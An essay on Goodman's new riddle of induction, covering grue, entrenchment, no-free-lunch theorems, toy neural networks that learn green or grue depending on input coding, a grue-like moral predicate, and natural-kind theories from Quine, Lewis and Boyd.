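# Goodman's new riddle of induction and the predicates that neural networks learn to project, moral ones included

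## Goodman's riddle, and why a trained network faces it

The new riddle of induction is a problem in the philosophy of science about how examples support general conclusions. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised it in a 1946 article and gave it its standard form in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Induction is reasoning from examined cases to unexamined ones, such as concluding that the next emerald will be green because every emerald so far has been green. Goodman showed that the same reasoning, applied to the same emeralds, can also lead to the conclusion that the next one will be blue. If both arguments have the same form and the same evidence, something else must determine which conclusion to draw, and philosophers still disagree about what. Computer programs that learn from examples face the same problem, which has a precise mathematical form in their case.

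This report uses three of Goodman's terms. A *predicate* is a word or a machine-learned classification that applies to some things and not to others. To *project* a predicate is to extend it from examined cases to new ones, and a predicate is *projectible* if its examined cases support doing so.

### Grue and bleen

For some fixed time t, the invented predicate "grue" applies to a thing if it is green and someone examines it before t, or if it is blue and nobody does. "Bleen" applies to blue things that someone examines before t and to green things that nobody does. A thing doesn't have to change colour to stay grue, though many readers have thought the definition requires it. An emerald that a jeweller examines before t is grue because it is green. An emerald that stays underground until after t is grue only if it is blue.

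Suppose that t is still in the future and that people have examined a thousand emeralds, all of them green. All thousand are then also grue. Speaks (2006), in the lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, sets out two parallel arguments. The first is that emerald 1 is green, emerald 2 is green, and so on to emerald 1,000, so all emeralds are green. The second replaces "green" with "grue" throughout and concludes that all emeralds are grue. Every premise in both arguments is true, but the conclusions contradict each other about every emerald that nobody examines before t. Speaks points out that either the argument about green is bad too, which means giving up on induction, or there is some relevant difference between the two arguments.

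The obvious difference between green and grue is that the definition of grue mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on which words we start with. A speaker whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen" would define a thing as green if it is examined before t and is grue, or is not examined before t and is bleen. This definition is correct (a green emerald examined before t is grue, and one not examined before t is bleen), and it mentions t just as often as our definition of grue does. So the date counts against grue only for someone who has already taken green and blue as the starting vocabulary, and that choice is what is in dispute. Speaks poses a dilemma for anyone who wants to ban time-bound words. A ban on words that explicitly refer to a time would allow "grue", since it is a single word like any other. A ban on words that could be analysed into terms referring to a time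 would also rule out "green" and every other word.

Calling green the simpler predicate runs into the same problem, because what counts as simple depends on the language. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) reports that Goodman gave this reply.

Richard Swinburne, a British philosopher, offered a better objection, based on how we test for the two predicates rather than how we define them. You can tell that a thing is green just by looking at it, but to tell that it is grue you also need to know whether t has passed. This asymmetry is real for creatures with eyes like ours, but it is harder to say how much it reveals about emeralds rather than about eyes. It also gives no guidance about a learner that takes in the world in some other form.

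### Goodman's question and Hume's

Goodman's riddle is different from the older problem that the future might not resemble the past. David Hume raised that problem in 1739, arguing that no logic takes us from past regularities to future ones and that we make the step by habit. As *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) explains, Goodman accepted that nothing guarantees our conjectures about the future. He asked why we treat some statements as legitimate conjectures and dismiss others that the data support equally well. In his own examples, finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is some reason to think the next piece will, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to think the man beside him is.

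Goodman's problem differs from Hume's in that it remains even if we assume that nature is uniform. That assumption does not settle whether to expect the next emerald to be green, because a world in which all emeralds are grue is also uniform, if grue is the respect in which we look for uniformity. Hume's appeal to habit does not help either, since past emeralds were as regularly grue as they were green, yet nobody has formed the habit of expecting grue ones. Goodman's own solution was that we project the predicates with the better record of past projection, a property he called entrenchment.

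### What the examples leave open

Machine learning turns the riddle into a counting exercise. In *supervised learning*, the most widely used kind, a program receives examples, each an input paired with its correct label, and returns a rule for labelling inputs it has not met. Abu-Mostafa (2012), in *Learning From Data*, a textbook, takes inputs that consist of three yes/no attributes, written as strings of 0s and 1s. There are 2³ = 8 such strings. A rule gives each of them one of two labels, black or white, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The learner sees five labelled strings:

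| String | Label |
|---|---|
| 000 | white |
| 001 | black |
| 010 | black |
| 011 | white |
| 100 | black |

The network never sees 101, 110 or 111. The five examples it does see rule out 248 of the 256 rules and leave eight, one for each way of labelling the three missing strings. For each missing string, four of the remaining rules give black and four give white.

Two surviving rules that are easy to state, "black when the number of 1s is odd" and "black when there is exactly one 1", both fit all five examples. They give different answers for 111, and nothing in the data shows which is right. Both rules look natural, although grue can give the impression that rival hypotheses are always contrived. Abu-Mostafa makes the same point with a puzzle of small black-and-white grids, in which "the pattern is symmetric" and "the top left square is white" both fit all six examples but give opposite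 answers on the test grid.

If each of the eight surviving rules is taken in turn as the truth, any one of them gets all three missing strings right once, two right three times, one right three times and none right once. Its average score is half, the same as a coin toss. A rule that got all five examples wrong would also average half on the missing three.

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general versions of this in the 1990s, now known as the *no-free-lunch theorems*. If a learning algorithm is trained on only some of the possible inputs, its error rate on the rest, averaged with equal weight over every possible binary labelling, is exactly one half, whatever the algorithm. The proof is close to Goodman's construction. Each labelling can be paired with another that matches it on all the training data and reverses it everywhere else. The algorithm makes the same predictions in both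 cases, so the unseen inputs it gets right under one labelling are the ones it gets wrong under the other, and its two error rates average one half.

Machine-learning researchers, Wolpert included, have usually credited the idea behind the no-free-lunch theorem to Hume. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that they should credit Goodman instead. Hume's argument implies that we can learn nothing from the data, whereas the theorem allows us to learn anything from them, and "for every 'green' concept there is a 'grue' concept". Lauc seems right about how the rival concepts are constructed, but the theorem establishes only that they exist. It treats all mappings from data to conclusions alike, even one that predicts a tasty breakfast after two tasteless ones, while Goodman wanted to know which mappings should count as induction.

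The averaging is also questionable. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object to the equal weights. If every labelling is equally probable, each label is in effect a separate coin toss, so seeing some labels gives no information about the others. Equal weighting therefore amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, which is what the theorem then concludes. Lauc himself notes that the result is fragile. It holds for a restricted set of concepts only if the set also contains every concept you can make by shuffling the labels among the inputs, and very few sets have that property.

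A more modest claim survives the objection, and it is more useful for the riddle. No procedure that works from data alone succeeds in every possible situation, so each one must favour some of the rules that fit its data over others. This preference is its *inductive bias*. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that the bias is explicit in many standard algorithms. The user supplies a model, meaning a set of candidate rules, and the algorithm is guaranteed only to do about as well as the best rule in that set. This is a sensible defence of the algorithms, but it moves Goodman's question to the person who chose the set, which may or may not include rules that use grue.

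### One set of data, two codings

A *neural network* is a learner made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, the *weights*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed *activation function*. The network's layers, connections and activation functions make up its *architecture*. Training sets the weights by *gradient descent*, which starts from some initial values, then repeatedly measures the error on the examples with a formula called the *loss* and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A network's *representation* of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces inside the network. Large networks usually go through *pretraining*, a long first run on broad data, and then *fine-tuning*, a later run on a narrower task.

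The smallest network that exhibits the riddle has a single unit, two inputs x₁ and x₂, and no activation function. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. Each object it has to classify has a colour g, which is +1 for green and −1 for blue, and a time s, which is +1 if someone examines the object before t and −1 otherwise. The label equals g. Someone examines every training object before t, so s is always +1 in training, and half of these objects are green. The loss is half the average squared difference between output and label.

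Suppose the designer feeds in colour and time directly, as the pair (g, s). Green training objects arrive as (1, 1) with label 1, and blue ones as (−1, 1) with label −1. The loss works out as

½ [(w₁ − 1)² + w₂²].

The slope of the loss with respect to w₂ is w₂, which starts at zero, so w₂ never moves. The slope with respect to w₁ is w₁ − 1, so with a step size of one half, w₁ goes through 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1. The weights converge to (1, 0), where the output is g, so the network has learned green.

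Another designer feeds in the pair (g × s, s). The product g × s is +1 for exactly the grue things and −1 for exactly the bleen ones. During training s is always 1, so g × s equals g, and the inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, 1) with the same labels as before. Every number in this training run is therefore the same as in the other. This run also ends at weights (1, 0), but the output is now g × s, so the network has learned grue.

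| Object | Input (g, s) | Output | Input (g × s, s) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, before t | (1, 1) | +1 | (1, 1) | +1 |
| Blue, before t | (−1, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| Green, after t | (1, −1) | +1 | (−1, −1) | −1 |
| Blue, after t | (−1, −1) | −1 | (1, −1) | +1 |

The two networks have the same architecture, the same weights and no training error. They agree about every object from before t and disagree about every object after it. Both codings give their networks the same information, since multiplying g by s gives g × s, and multiplying g × s by s gives g back. This is an arithmetic version of Goodman's symmetry argument, and it answers the objection that g × s is contrived while g is simple.

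The codings matter here because a single linear unit cannot multiply its inputs. With inputs (g, s), no setting of the weights produces grue on all four kinds of object; with inputs (g × s, s), no setting produces green. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's terms, each designer chose a model that left the other's predicate out. The starting weights make no difference, because (1, 0) is the only pair that fits examples of both colours. They would matter in Goodman's original case, where all the examples are green emeralds. Every training input is then (1, 1) with label 1, any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, and gradient descent from zero stops at (½, ½). On the (g, s) coding, that network outputs 0 for a green object after t, which does not classify it either way. Different starting weights would give a different output.

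No engineer would choose the grue coding by hand, since a camera responds to light without needing a clock. But in a deep network, the later layers work on representations that the earlier layers have computed, and training shapes those representations without anyone choosing them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) argues that machine-learning researchers now confront questions akin to Goodman's because deep networks pick up features that humans cannot make sense of.

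Language models, the networks that predict how a text continues, also face the riddle. Philosophers dispute how to describe their training. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) calls it induction throughout, because gradient descent alters a model slightly with each bit of data, and rejects a rival account on which training refutes hypotheses and replaces them with simple new ones. The riddle arises on either account. Goodman's term also has a separate use, in inferences about the models themselves. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) asks when evidence about how a language model is connected to the world (for example, through testimony but not perception) supports expectations about its success on nearby tasks.

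### A grue-like moral predicate

Goodman's riddle can also be posed with "wrong" in place of "green". Suppose people label thousands of descriptions of acts as wrong or not wrong, and a network learns from the labels. We can define an act as "grong" if it is among the labelled acts and is wrong, or is not among them and is not wrong. Every wrong act in the training data is then also grong. The definitions are symmetric, as they are for "green" and "grue", since an act is wrong if it is labelled and grong, or unlabelled and not grong.

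Grong is a toy example, and the rival predicates to worry about are more ordinary. If every wrong act in the data injures a human being and no other act does, then "wrong" and "injures a human being" fit the labels equally well. The two predicates differ on cruelty to a dog and on a broken promise that hurts nobody, and the labels don't determine which predicate the network should project.

Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, use grue to show that data alone do not separate good inductions from bad ones. They then argue that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits, can conflict with fairness. For example, a program that learns from twenty years of biased hiring may settle on the simple hypothesis that women perform worse. They do not apply the riddle to the word "fair" itself, but it can be applied to another of their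 examples, which they give to illustrate how fairness depends on context. In that example, a system counts as fair only if it makes false positives at the same rate for two groups. In hiring, a false positive is an unsuitable person who gets a job and may soon lose it. In predicting who will reoffend, it can be a person who stays in jail by mistake, and equal rates there may prolong an existing injustice. So a predicate that matches "fair" well enough across hiring decisions can fail to match it in the courts. Deng and Varzi describe the example but do not measure it in a trained system. They also assume that what is fair varies with context, and someone who denied that would say that fairness never consisted in equal false-positive rates. Either way, hiring data alone would not reveal the mistake of equating the two.

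We can check a prediction about emeralds by waiting until t and looking. The no-free-lunch theorem likewise defines error relative to a true labelling, which exists even though the learner does not know it. For a moral predicate such as "wrong", however, people supply both the labels and any later check. If a network and its human judges disagree about a new act, the network may have projected the wrong predicate, or the judges may be mistaken. To ask which it is, we have to assume that there is a fact about whether the act is wrong.

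That supposition is close to *moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are true and that their truth is *stance-independent*, meaning that it does not depend on what anyone believes, feels or prefers. A realist can hold that one way of extending "wrong" to new acts is correct and that grong and its relatives are errors. An anti-realist has to explain the difference between good and bad extensions some other way, perhaps by how people would go on using the word. If a network learns "wrong" from some cases and then gets new ones right, whether it has found something objective depends on the sense of "objective". The word can mean that competent judges agree, that networks of different designs arrive at the same classification, or that the classification would be correct whatever anyone thought of it. Evidence for either kind of agreement is not yet evidence for stance-independence. If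 the people who label the training cases and the people who mark the test all share one mistaken predicate, a network that projects it will get a perfect score.

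## The view that projectible predicates are the entrenched ones

Goodman's own solution is to favour the predicates that have been projected more often in the past. In the fourth chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, he worked out rules that use this record to sort good hypotheses from bad ones.

### The rules

The rules cover hypotheses of the form "All A are B". Such a hypothesis is *supported* if someone has found an A that is B, *violated* if someone has found an A that is not B, and *exhausted* if no unexamined A remains. Goodman considers only hypotheses that are supported, unviolated and unexhausted. Far too many hypotheses meet these conditions, including the grue ones, and some contradict each other.

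Goodman settles these conflicts by comparing how entrenched the predicates are. A predicate becomes more entrenched each time somebody projects it, that is, adopts a hypothesis containing it when some cases have come out right and others are still open. The projection counts even if the hypothesis later turns out false. One hypothesis *overrides* a conflicting one if its predicate is much better entrenched in one position (A or B) and at least as well entrenched in the other. A hypothesis is projectible if all its rivals are overridden. If two hypotheses conflict and neither overrides the other, neither is projectible until new evidence violates one of them.

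Strictly speaking, entrenchment belongs to the class of things a predicate applies to, not to the word. French speakers who project "vert" therefore help entrench the same class as English speakers who project "green", and a new abbreviation for "green" is immediately as entrenched as "green".

With a thousand green emeralds examined before t, the elimination of grue goes as follows.

1. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" each have a thousand supporting cases.
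2. Nobody has found an emerald that is not green, or one that is not grue, so neither hypothesis is violated.
3. Many emeralds are still underground, so neither is exhausted.
4. The two conflict over every emerald that nobody examines before t.
5. Both have "emerald" in the A position, so there is no difference there.
6. In the B position, "green" has a long record of projection and "grue" has almost none. The green hypothesis overrides the grue one.

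The example has a flaw. "Emerald" means "green beryl", so emeralds are green by definition. In *Again With the Grue!*, Roberts (2014) notes this and sets it aside. The steps of the argument would be the same for any stone whose name doesn't specify its colour.

The entrenchment of the A predicate matters too. Goodman defined an "emeruby" as an emerald that someone examines before t or a ruby that nobody examines before t. The thousand green emeralds support "All emerubies are green", whose B predicate is well entrenched. But this hypothesis implies that rubies not examined before t are green, which conflicts with "All rubies are red". "Red" is about as well entrenched as "green", and "ruby" is far better entrenched than "emeruby", so Goodman rejects the hypothesis about emerubies.

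### New predicates and over-hypotheses

A rule that rewards long use seems to shut out every new scientific term. Goodman's answer was that a new predicate can inherit entrenchment.

Suppose a shopkeeper has emptied thirty bags from a shipment of marbles. Each bag held marbles of a single shade, though the shade varied from bag to bag. Before noon she draws five marbles from bag 31, all of a bluish green she has no word for, so she calls it "verdel". A rival word, "verdock", applies to verdel things examined before noon and to scarlet things not examined before noon. "All marbles in bag 31 are verdel" and "All marbles in bag 31 are verdock" are both supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and they conflict over every marble still in the bag at noon. Nobody has projected either predicate before, so counting past projections gives a tie.

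Goodman breaks the tie with predicates that apply to whole classes. "Shade" applies to the class of verdel things, just as it applies to the classes of scarlet and lemon yellow things, so in his terms it is a *parent predicate* of "verdel". Dyers and painters have projected "shade" for centuries, for instance in expecting all the cloth from one vat to match. "Shade" does not apply to the class of verdock things, and any parent predicate that does has no such record. So "verdel" inherits more entrenchment than "verdock", and the verdel hypothesis overrides its rival.

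The thirty empty bags support the hypothesis "Every bagful in this shipment is of a single shade". This is an *over-hypothesis* of "All marbles in bag 31 are verdel", because each of its two predicates is a parent of the corresponding predicate in the hypothesis about bag 31. It strengthens the prediction about that bag so much that one marble, instead of five, would have been enough for some confidence. An over-hypothesis must itself be projectible to do this, and Goodman gave more weight to a specific one (about this shipment) than to a sweeping one (about collections of objects in general). An over-hypothesis can also weaken a prediction. If the thirty bags had all held mixtures, five verdel marbles would be poor evidence about the rest of bag 31.

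### A description of practice

Most readers want more from a solution to the riddle than a record of what people have said. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, argues that they are asking a different question from Goodman's. They want to know why acceptable inductions deserve our trust, whereas Goodman set out only to distinguish acceptable inductions from unacceptable ones, and he thought that nothing further remained to be done.

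Goodman modeled the justification of induction on that of deduction. We justify a deduction by showing that it follows the rules, and we justify the rules by showing that they fit the deductions we accept. When a rule and a deduction clash, we give up whichever we are more willing to lose. John Rawls later called this mutual adjustment *reflective equilibrium* and used it in moral philosophy. Goodman held that inductive rules need no other justification either. We accept deductive rules even though they don't guarantee that the premises of a valid argument are true.

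The description still has to be informative. "Good inductions are those that use projectible predicates" is accurate but useless, because we can't apply it without already knowing which inductions are good. We seem able to look up the record of past projection without knowing that.

But if we only want a description, it isn't obvious why Goodman rejected a ban on predicates that mention a date. Speakers who grew up with "grue" would get the opposite result from the ban, but we don't speak their language. Dorst finds Goodman's answer in his 1960 reply to Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein, who had proposed that one picture can represent a projectible predicate. On their view, a painter needs one pigment for green things but two for grue things, green before t and blue after. Goodman answered that a painter could adopt a convention on which black and white cross-hatching stands for grue, and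 then one picture would do. To exclude that convention, Barker and Achinstein would have to insist on the customary ways of representing colour, and Goodman thought we might as well appeal to custom directly.

Dorst extends this reply to a test that Frank Jackson proposed in 1975, which asks whether the examined emeralds would still have had the property if nobody had examined them before t. They would still have been green but not grue. On the usual account, though, we evaluate such a claim by considering the most similar possible situation in which nobody examined them, and a speaker of the grue language could rank situations differently. So the test depends on our customary standard of similarity. The argument undermines every criterion except entrenchment, which is already a matter of custom.

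### Ties between well-entrenched hypotheses

The rules do not decide between conflicting hypotheses when the predicates of both are well entrenched. Suppose an explorer has seen many ravens, all black and none of them in the Arctic, and many Arctic birds, all white and none of them ravens. "All ravens are black" and "All Arctic birds are white" conflict over any raven in the Arctic. All the predicates are well entrenched, so neither hypothesis overrides the other and neither is projectible.

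Suspending judgement about an Arctic raven is sensible, although ravens do live there and are black. But the rules also stop the explorer from using "All ravens are black" to predict the colour of the next raven in Wales, a restriction nobody would accept. She can avoid the conflict by adopting "All ravens outside the Arctic are black" instead. A critic can look for another familiar group that overlaps with the remaining ravens and whose examined members all have some other colour. If there is always such a group, no hypothesis is ever projectible.

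This sort of trouble matters more to Goodman than a demand for guarantees, because the only standard he recognised was fit with accepted practice. The philosopher Andrzej Zabludowski repeatedly attacked the theory in print between 1974 and 1982, and Goodman and his collaborator Joseph Ullian wrote a series of replies. Dorst calls the attacks ingenious and the replies equally brilliant.

### Finding out what people have projected

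Goodman assumed that we can find out which predicates have the better record. Dorst argues that he was not entitled to assume this. Entrenchment belongs to classes, so knowing that people have often said "green" is not enough unless we also know which things the word applies to as they use it.

Suppose you want to know whether your neighbour has been projecting green or grue. Everything he has pointed to and called green was also grue, since t has not arrived. He can tell you that green things will still look green after t, but someone who used "green" for grue things would say the same. Everyone's agreement about the word so far doesn't help either, because it covers only cases from before t.

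Goodman rejected the idea that innate dispositions, which W. V. Quine thought evolution had shaped, explain our choice of predicates. A disposition to pick out green things rather than grue ones would need some feature of the green things to respond to. Goodman argued that any such feature would itself be the mark of projectibility, so we would not need entrenchment. He concluded that our starting predicates were "chance choices sanctified by habit". If so, human nature gives us no reason to expect other people's choices to match ours, though people who see the same samples do tend to generalize in the same way.

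The same difficulty arises in a puzzle about rules that Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein and published in 1982. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic claims that by "plus" she always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so to be consistent she should answer 5. All her past sums fit both functions. She may reply that she learned to add by counting two heaps of marbles together. The sceptic answers that by "count" she meant "quount", which gives the same result as counting unless someone made the heap by combining two others, at least one with 57 or more marbles, in which case it gives 5. The sceptic can likewise reinterpret the words in any further rule she cites.

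Dorst thinks Goodman's riddle is a special case of this puzzle. Appealing to one's own past usage does not avoid the puzzle. If only the record of use distinguishes green from grue, nothing made a person's earlier uses of "green" count towards the record for green rather than the record for grue.

Goodman could reply that we obviously know what our neighbours mean by "green", since he wrote that every philosophical problem takes some things as clear in order to explain others. Dorst objects that the same doubts apply to our words as to nature, so it is arbitrary to take only one as clear. That seems too strong. Most people do take ordinary meaning for granted, and Dorst leaves open whether we should accept Goodman's assumptions or treat the conclusion as a reason to reject them. But if Goodman can take ordinary meanings for granted, so can Barker and Achinstein. Their pigment test then separates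 green from grue without appealing to past use, which weakens Goodman's case by leaving entrenchment as one workable description among several.

### Whether history can justify

The most common objection to entrenchment is that a predicate's past use has no bearing on what colour emeralds are. If a community had projected "grue" for centuries, Goodman's rules would favour "grue" there, and at t those people would presumably be wrong about emeralds. Goodman accepted that predicates get their standing from use, and wrote that "the well entrenched predicates have thereby become the right ones". He could add that a valid induction may always have a false conclusion, but his theory still gives no reason to expect our predicates to do better than theirs.

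A defender can try to argue that the record of "green" is more than an accident of language, because rivals like grue whose dates have already passed would have failed. Take "green if someone examined it before 1900, and otherwise blue". Anyone who projected it in 1899 would have expected emeralds first examined after that year to be blue, and would soon have found green ones. The same goes for every other past date, while "green" has succeeded throughout.

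This makes entrenchment look less arbitrary, but it repeats the riddle one level up. Such predicates have failed whenever their dates have arrived. That evidence fits the hypothesis that they always fail and, equally well, the hypothesis that they fail for dates before t and succeed for t itself. Dorst constructs a similar rival to Goodman's own rule. Call a hypothesis "protoprojectible" if it is projectible and the time is before t, or unprojectible and the time is after t. Every success so far of the rule "entrenched hypotheses are projectible" is also a success of "entrenched hypotheses are protoprojectible". Preferring the rule with the more familiar word would assume what is at issue. Dorst does not think this ruins Goodman's theory, and it is hard to see how any rule tested only in the past could escape the problem.

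### Doing without projectibility

Another response is to stop sorting predicates into projectible and unprojectible ones. Roberts tries this with an idea from the philosopher D. C. Williams, who in 1947 based induction on the *statistical syllogism*: if most Fs are G and x is an F, then x is more likely than not to be G, unless we know something that makes x unusual. Most large samples resemble the population they come from, so our sample probably does too. Roberts treats all predicates as equal for this purpose, and holds that the grue argument must go wrong somewhere other than in its predicate. But the argument about samples also works for grue, so Roberts's response depends on what counts as knowing that our sample is unusual.

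One can instead judge the predictions a hypothesis makes. "All emeralds are grue" implies that there is a green emerald if and only if there is an emerald examined before t. When we examine a green emerald before t, both halves are true. But we have separate evidence for each half, because the stone's look shows that it is green and a calendar shows the date, and either could be mistaken without the other. On this approach, a prediction is *arbitrary* if one part of the evidence establishes only its first half and another part establishes only its second.

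"All emeralds are green" has a matching implication, that there is a grue emerald if and only if there is an emerald examined before t. This prediction is not arbitrary, because we cannot establish that an emerald is grue without establishing when it was examined. Any evidence that shows there is a grue emerald therefore also shows that there is an emerald examined before t. Restating everything in terms of grue and bleen gives the same result, because the evidence does not change. This turns Swinburne's observation about how we test for the two predicates into a formal criterion that does not depend on the predicates' past use.

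The criterion depends on how the learner receives the evidence. For the network in the previous section that received g × s and s, the first input alone establishes that an object is grue, while both inputs are needed to establish that it is green. "All emeralds are green" is therefore now the hypothesis with the arbitrary prediction. A defender can accept this, since arbitrariness is a relation between a prediction and someone's evidence. But an engineer then cannot use the criterion to choose a coding.

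### Entrenchment in a network

A trained network has a history too, so we can define entrenchment for it. A classification is entrenched to the extent that past training relied on it, or on another that sorts inputs the same way, to reduce the network's loss. Structure shared by several earlier tasks is more entrenched than structure that only one needed. A new label inherits entrenchment if it matches a distinction the network already represents, or belongs to a family of distinctions (such as shades) that the network has learned to draw.

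A small calculation shows how this could settle a choice between green and grue. Suppose pretraining has left a network with two internal features, one equal to a × g and the other to b × (g × s), where the sizes a and b reflect how much earlier tasks used each distinction. Fine-tuning keeps the features fixed and trains two output weights, starting from zero, on objects examined before t. There s is always 1, so both features track the label perfectly. Gradient descent increases each weight in proportion to the size of its feature and stops when the outputs match the labels, at weights a/(a² + b²) and b/(a² + b²). For a green object after t, the output is then

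(a² − b²) / (a² + b²).

If a is 3 and b is 1, the output is 0.8 and the network has projected green. If a is 1 and b is 3, the output is −0.8 and it has projected grue. The two cases have the same fine-tuning labels and differ only in the strength of the earlier features. Real networks also adjust their features during fine-tuning, so experiments are needed to find out how much their training history determines which predicate they project.

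The analogy holds in one respect. Renaming the output of a classifier like this "vert" would change nothing, just as words for the same things share their entrenchment in Goodman's theory.

In other respects the comparison between entrenchment and training fails. People project a predicate by adopting a hypothesis that others can discuss and reject, whereas a network changes its weights by small amounts and never adopts or withdraws a statement. A network also doesn't choose its vocabulary through public practice. Engineers choose the labels and the loss, and a language model's vocabulary comes largely from text that people wrote, in which "green" is common and "grue" appears mostly in philosophy. Such a model may inherit human entrenchment from this text without taking part in the practice behind it. For Goodman, justification consisted in people adjusting their rules and their inferences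 to each other. A network's training history can explain why it projects one predicate rather than another, but no such adjustment justifies the result.

Dorst's difficulty is milder for a network in one way, because we don't have to wait until t to feed the small network an object with s set to −1 and see whether it has learned green or grue. Kripke considered a similar answer to his puzzle about the person adding 68 and 57, that she means plus because she is disposed to answer 125. He replied that people are also disposed to make mistakes, so a disposition settles what someone will answer but not what she ought to answer. Likewise, if a network has learned to apply "wrong" to descriptions of acts, we can find out which predicate it projects by running it on new descriptions, but we need some standard other than its own behaviour to call any of its answers an error.

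## The view that projectible predicates name natural properties

Goodman refused to look for a feature of green things that would explain why we project "green", because finding one would make entrenchment unnecessary. Many philosophers are willing to give entrenchment up. They think that green things really are alike and grue things are not, and that induction works when our predicates track such similarities. If they are right, the imagined community that had long projected "grue" was mistaken, however well entrenched the word was.

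The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests. Chemical elements are the standard example. The American philosophers W. V. Quine, David Lewis and Richard Boyd each developed this idea, but they disagree about what makes a grouping natural.

### Inherited similarity

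Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, discusses grue alongside an older puzzle from Carl Hempel. A black raven lends some support to "All ravens are black". This is logically equivalent to "All non-black things are non-ravens", which a green leaf supports in the same way, so a green leaf seems to be evidence about ravens. Quine answered both puzzles by saying that a predicate is projectible only if it picks out a kind. Ravens form a kind, but non-ravens are too varied to form one. Green things also form a kind because they are alike in colour, but grue things do not, since one may be green and another blue.

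This moves the question to what makes things similar. Quine thought that animals are born with a standard of similarity. If you reward an animal for responding to a red circle, it will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without such a standard, every new stimulus would be equally similar to the old one, and the animal could never form a habit. In a passage quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he writes that our standard, so far as it fits the regularities of nature, is presumably a product of natural selection.

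Quine trusted the inherited standard of similarity only as a starting point. Colour helps animals find food, but it is a poor guide to chemistry. Scientists regroup things by trial and error and keep the groupings that lead to better predictions, so their standard gradually moves away from the inherited one.

Selection cannot have favoured green over grue if t is still in the future, because ancestors who expected grue would have made the same predictions about every plant and predator they met. Quine could fairly reply that he was using science to explain why our inductions succeed, not trying to convince someone who doubts induction. But the explanation works only if there is a real similarity for the inherited standard to match.

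### Naturalness by degrees

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, tried to say what that similarity consists in. Lewis uses "property" for any class of actual or possible things, however miscellaneous. Grue is a property in this sense, and any two things share infinitely many properties, so counting shared properties does not show how alike they are. Lewis therefore calls a small minority of properties *natural*. Sharing one of these makes things resemble each other, and they are also the properties that matter to what things can cause. The most basic are *perfectly natural*. Lewis looked to physics to identify them, and electric charge is a plausible example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* notes that some moral realists would add goodness.

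Other properties are natural to some degree. On Lewis's measure, as Dorr and Hawthorne state it in *Naturalness*, one property is more natural than another if it has a simpler definition in terms of perfectly natural properties. Even green needs a long definition, covering all the surfaces that reflect light in the right way. Suppose, with invented figures, that green and blue each take 1,000 symbols to define and the clause about examination before t takes 100. Grue then takes about 2,100. Goodman's speaker can still define green in terms of grue, bleen and t, but that definition is longer than 1,000 symbols when written out in the vocabulary of physics. The two languages are no longer symmetrical because neither speaker gets to choose the vocabulary for the comparison.

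The measure is less precise than the figures suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties* points out that the ranking may depend heavily on which ways of building complex predicates we allow. Even a complete physics might not settle which properties are perfectly natural.

Lewis had a separate reason for wanting a privileged vocabulary. On his account, the laws of nature are the regularities in whichever true system best combines simplicity with information. For any true system S, however complicated, one could define a predicate F that applies to everything in worlds where S holds and to nothing in other worlds. "Everything is F" would then carry the same information as S in one short axiom. Since any true system could be made this simple, the best system would include every truth, and every accidental regularity would be a law. Lewis therefore requires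 the axioms to use only words for perfectly natural properties. This is also why he thought that physicists discover laws and natural properties together. They posited the "colours" of quarks, for example, because they could find no satisfactory laws without them.

Lewis also used naturalness to explain what words and thoughts are about. He answered Kripke's sceptic by saying that plus is a more natural meaning than quus, which is "worse by a disjunction".

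### Mechanisms that hold kinds together

Boyd's account, which he began to develop in a 1988 essay on moral realism, fits biological kinds better than Lewis's does. For Boyd, a natural kind is a family of properties that occur together because of some mechanism. Tigers share stripes, large teeth and much of their internal anatomy because they inherit similar genes and breed with each other. No single property is necessary (a toothless white tiger is still a tiger), and we should expect borderline cases.

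The mechanism explains why induction over the kind succeeds. If fifty tigers have a certain enzyme in their livers, the next one probably has it too, because tigers inherit their enzymes in the same way as their stripes. No such mechanism supports projecting "grue". Chromium atoms give many emeralds their colour, and they absorb the same light whether or not anyone has examined the stone, and we know of nothing else that would make the unexamined stones blue.

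The philosopher P. D. Magnus objects that electrons are a natural kind although no mechanism holds their charge and mass together. He therefore thinks Boyd described what underlies some natural kinds rather than what it is to be a natural kind.

### Whether naturalness explains projectibility

Boyd also held that a kind is natural because it is apt for induction and explanation. On that account alone, saying that induction over tigers succeeds because tigers are a natural kind would be empty. The mechanism adds something that biologists can investigate. But to rely on the mechanism we have to project it, and the riddle arises again over what chromium will do after t. So a mechanism can explain why an induction succeeds, but it does not help us decide which predicates to project in the first place.

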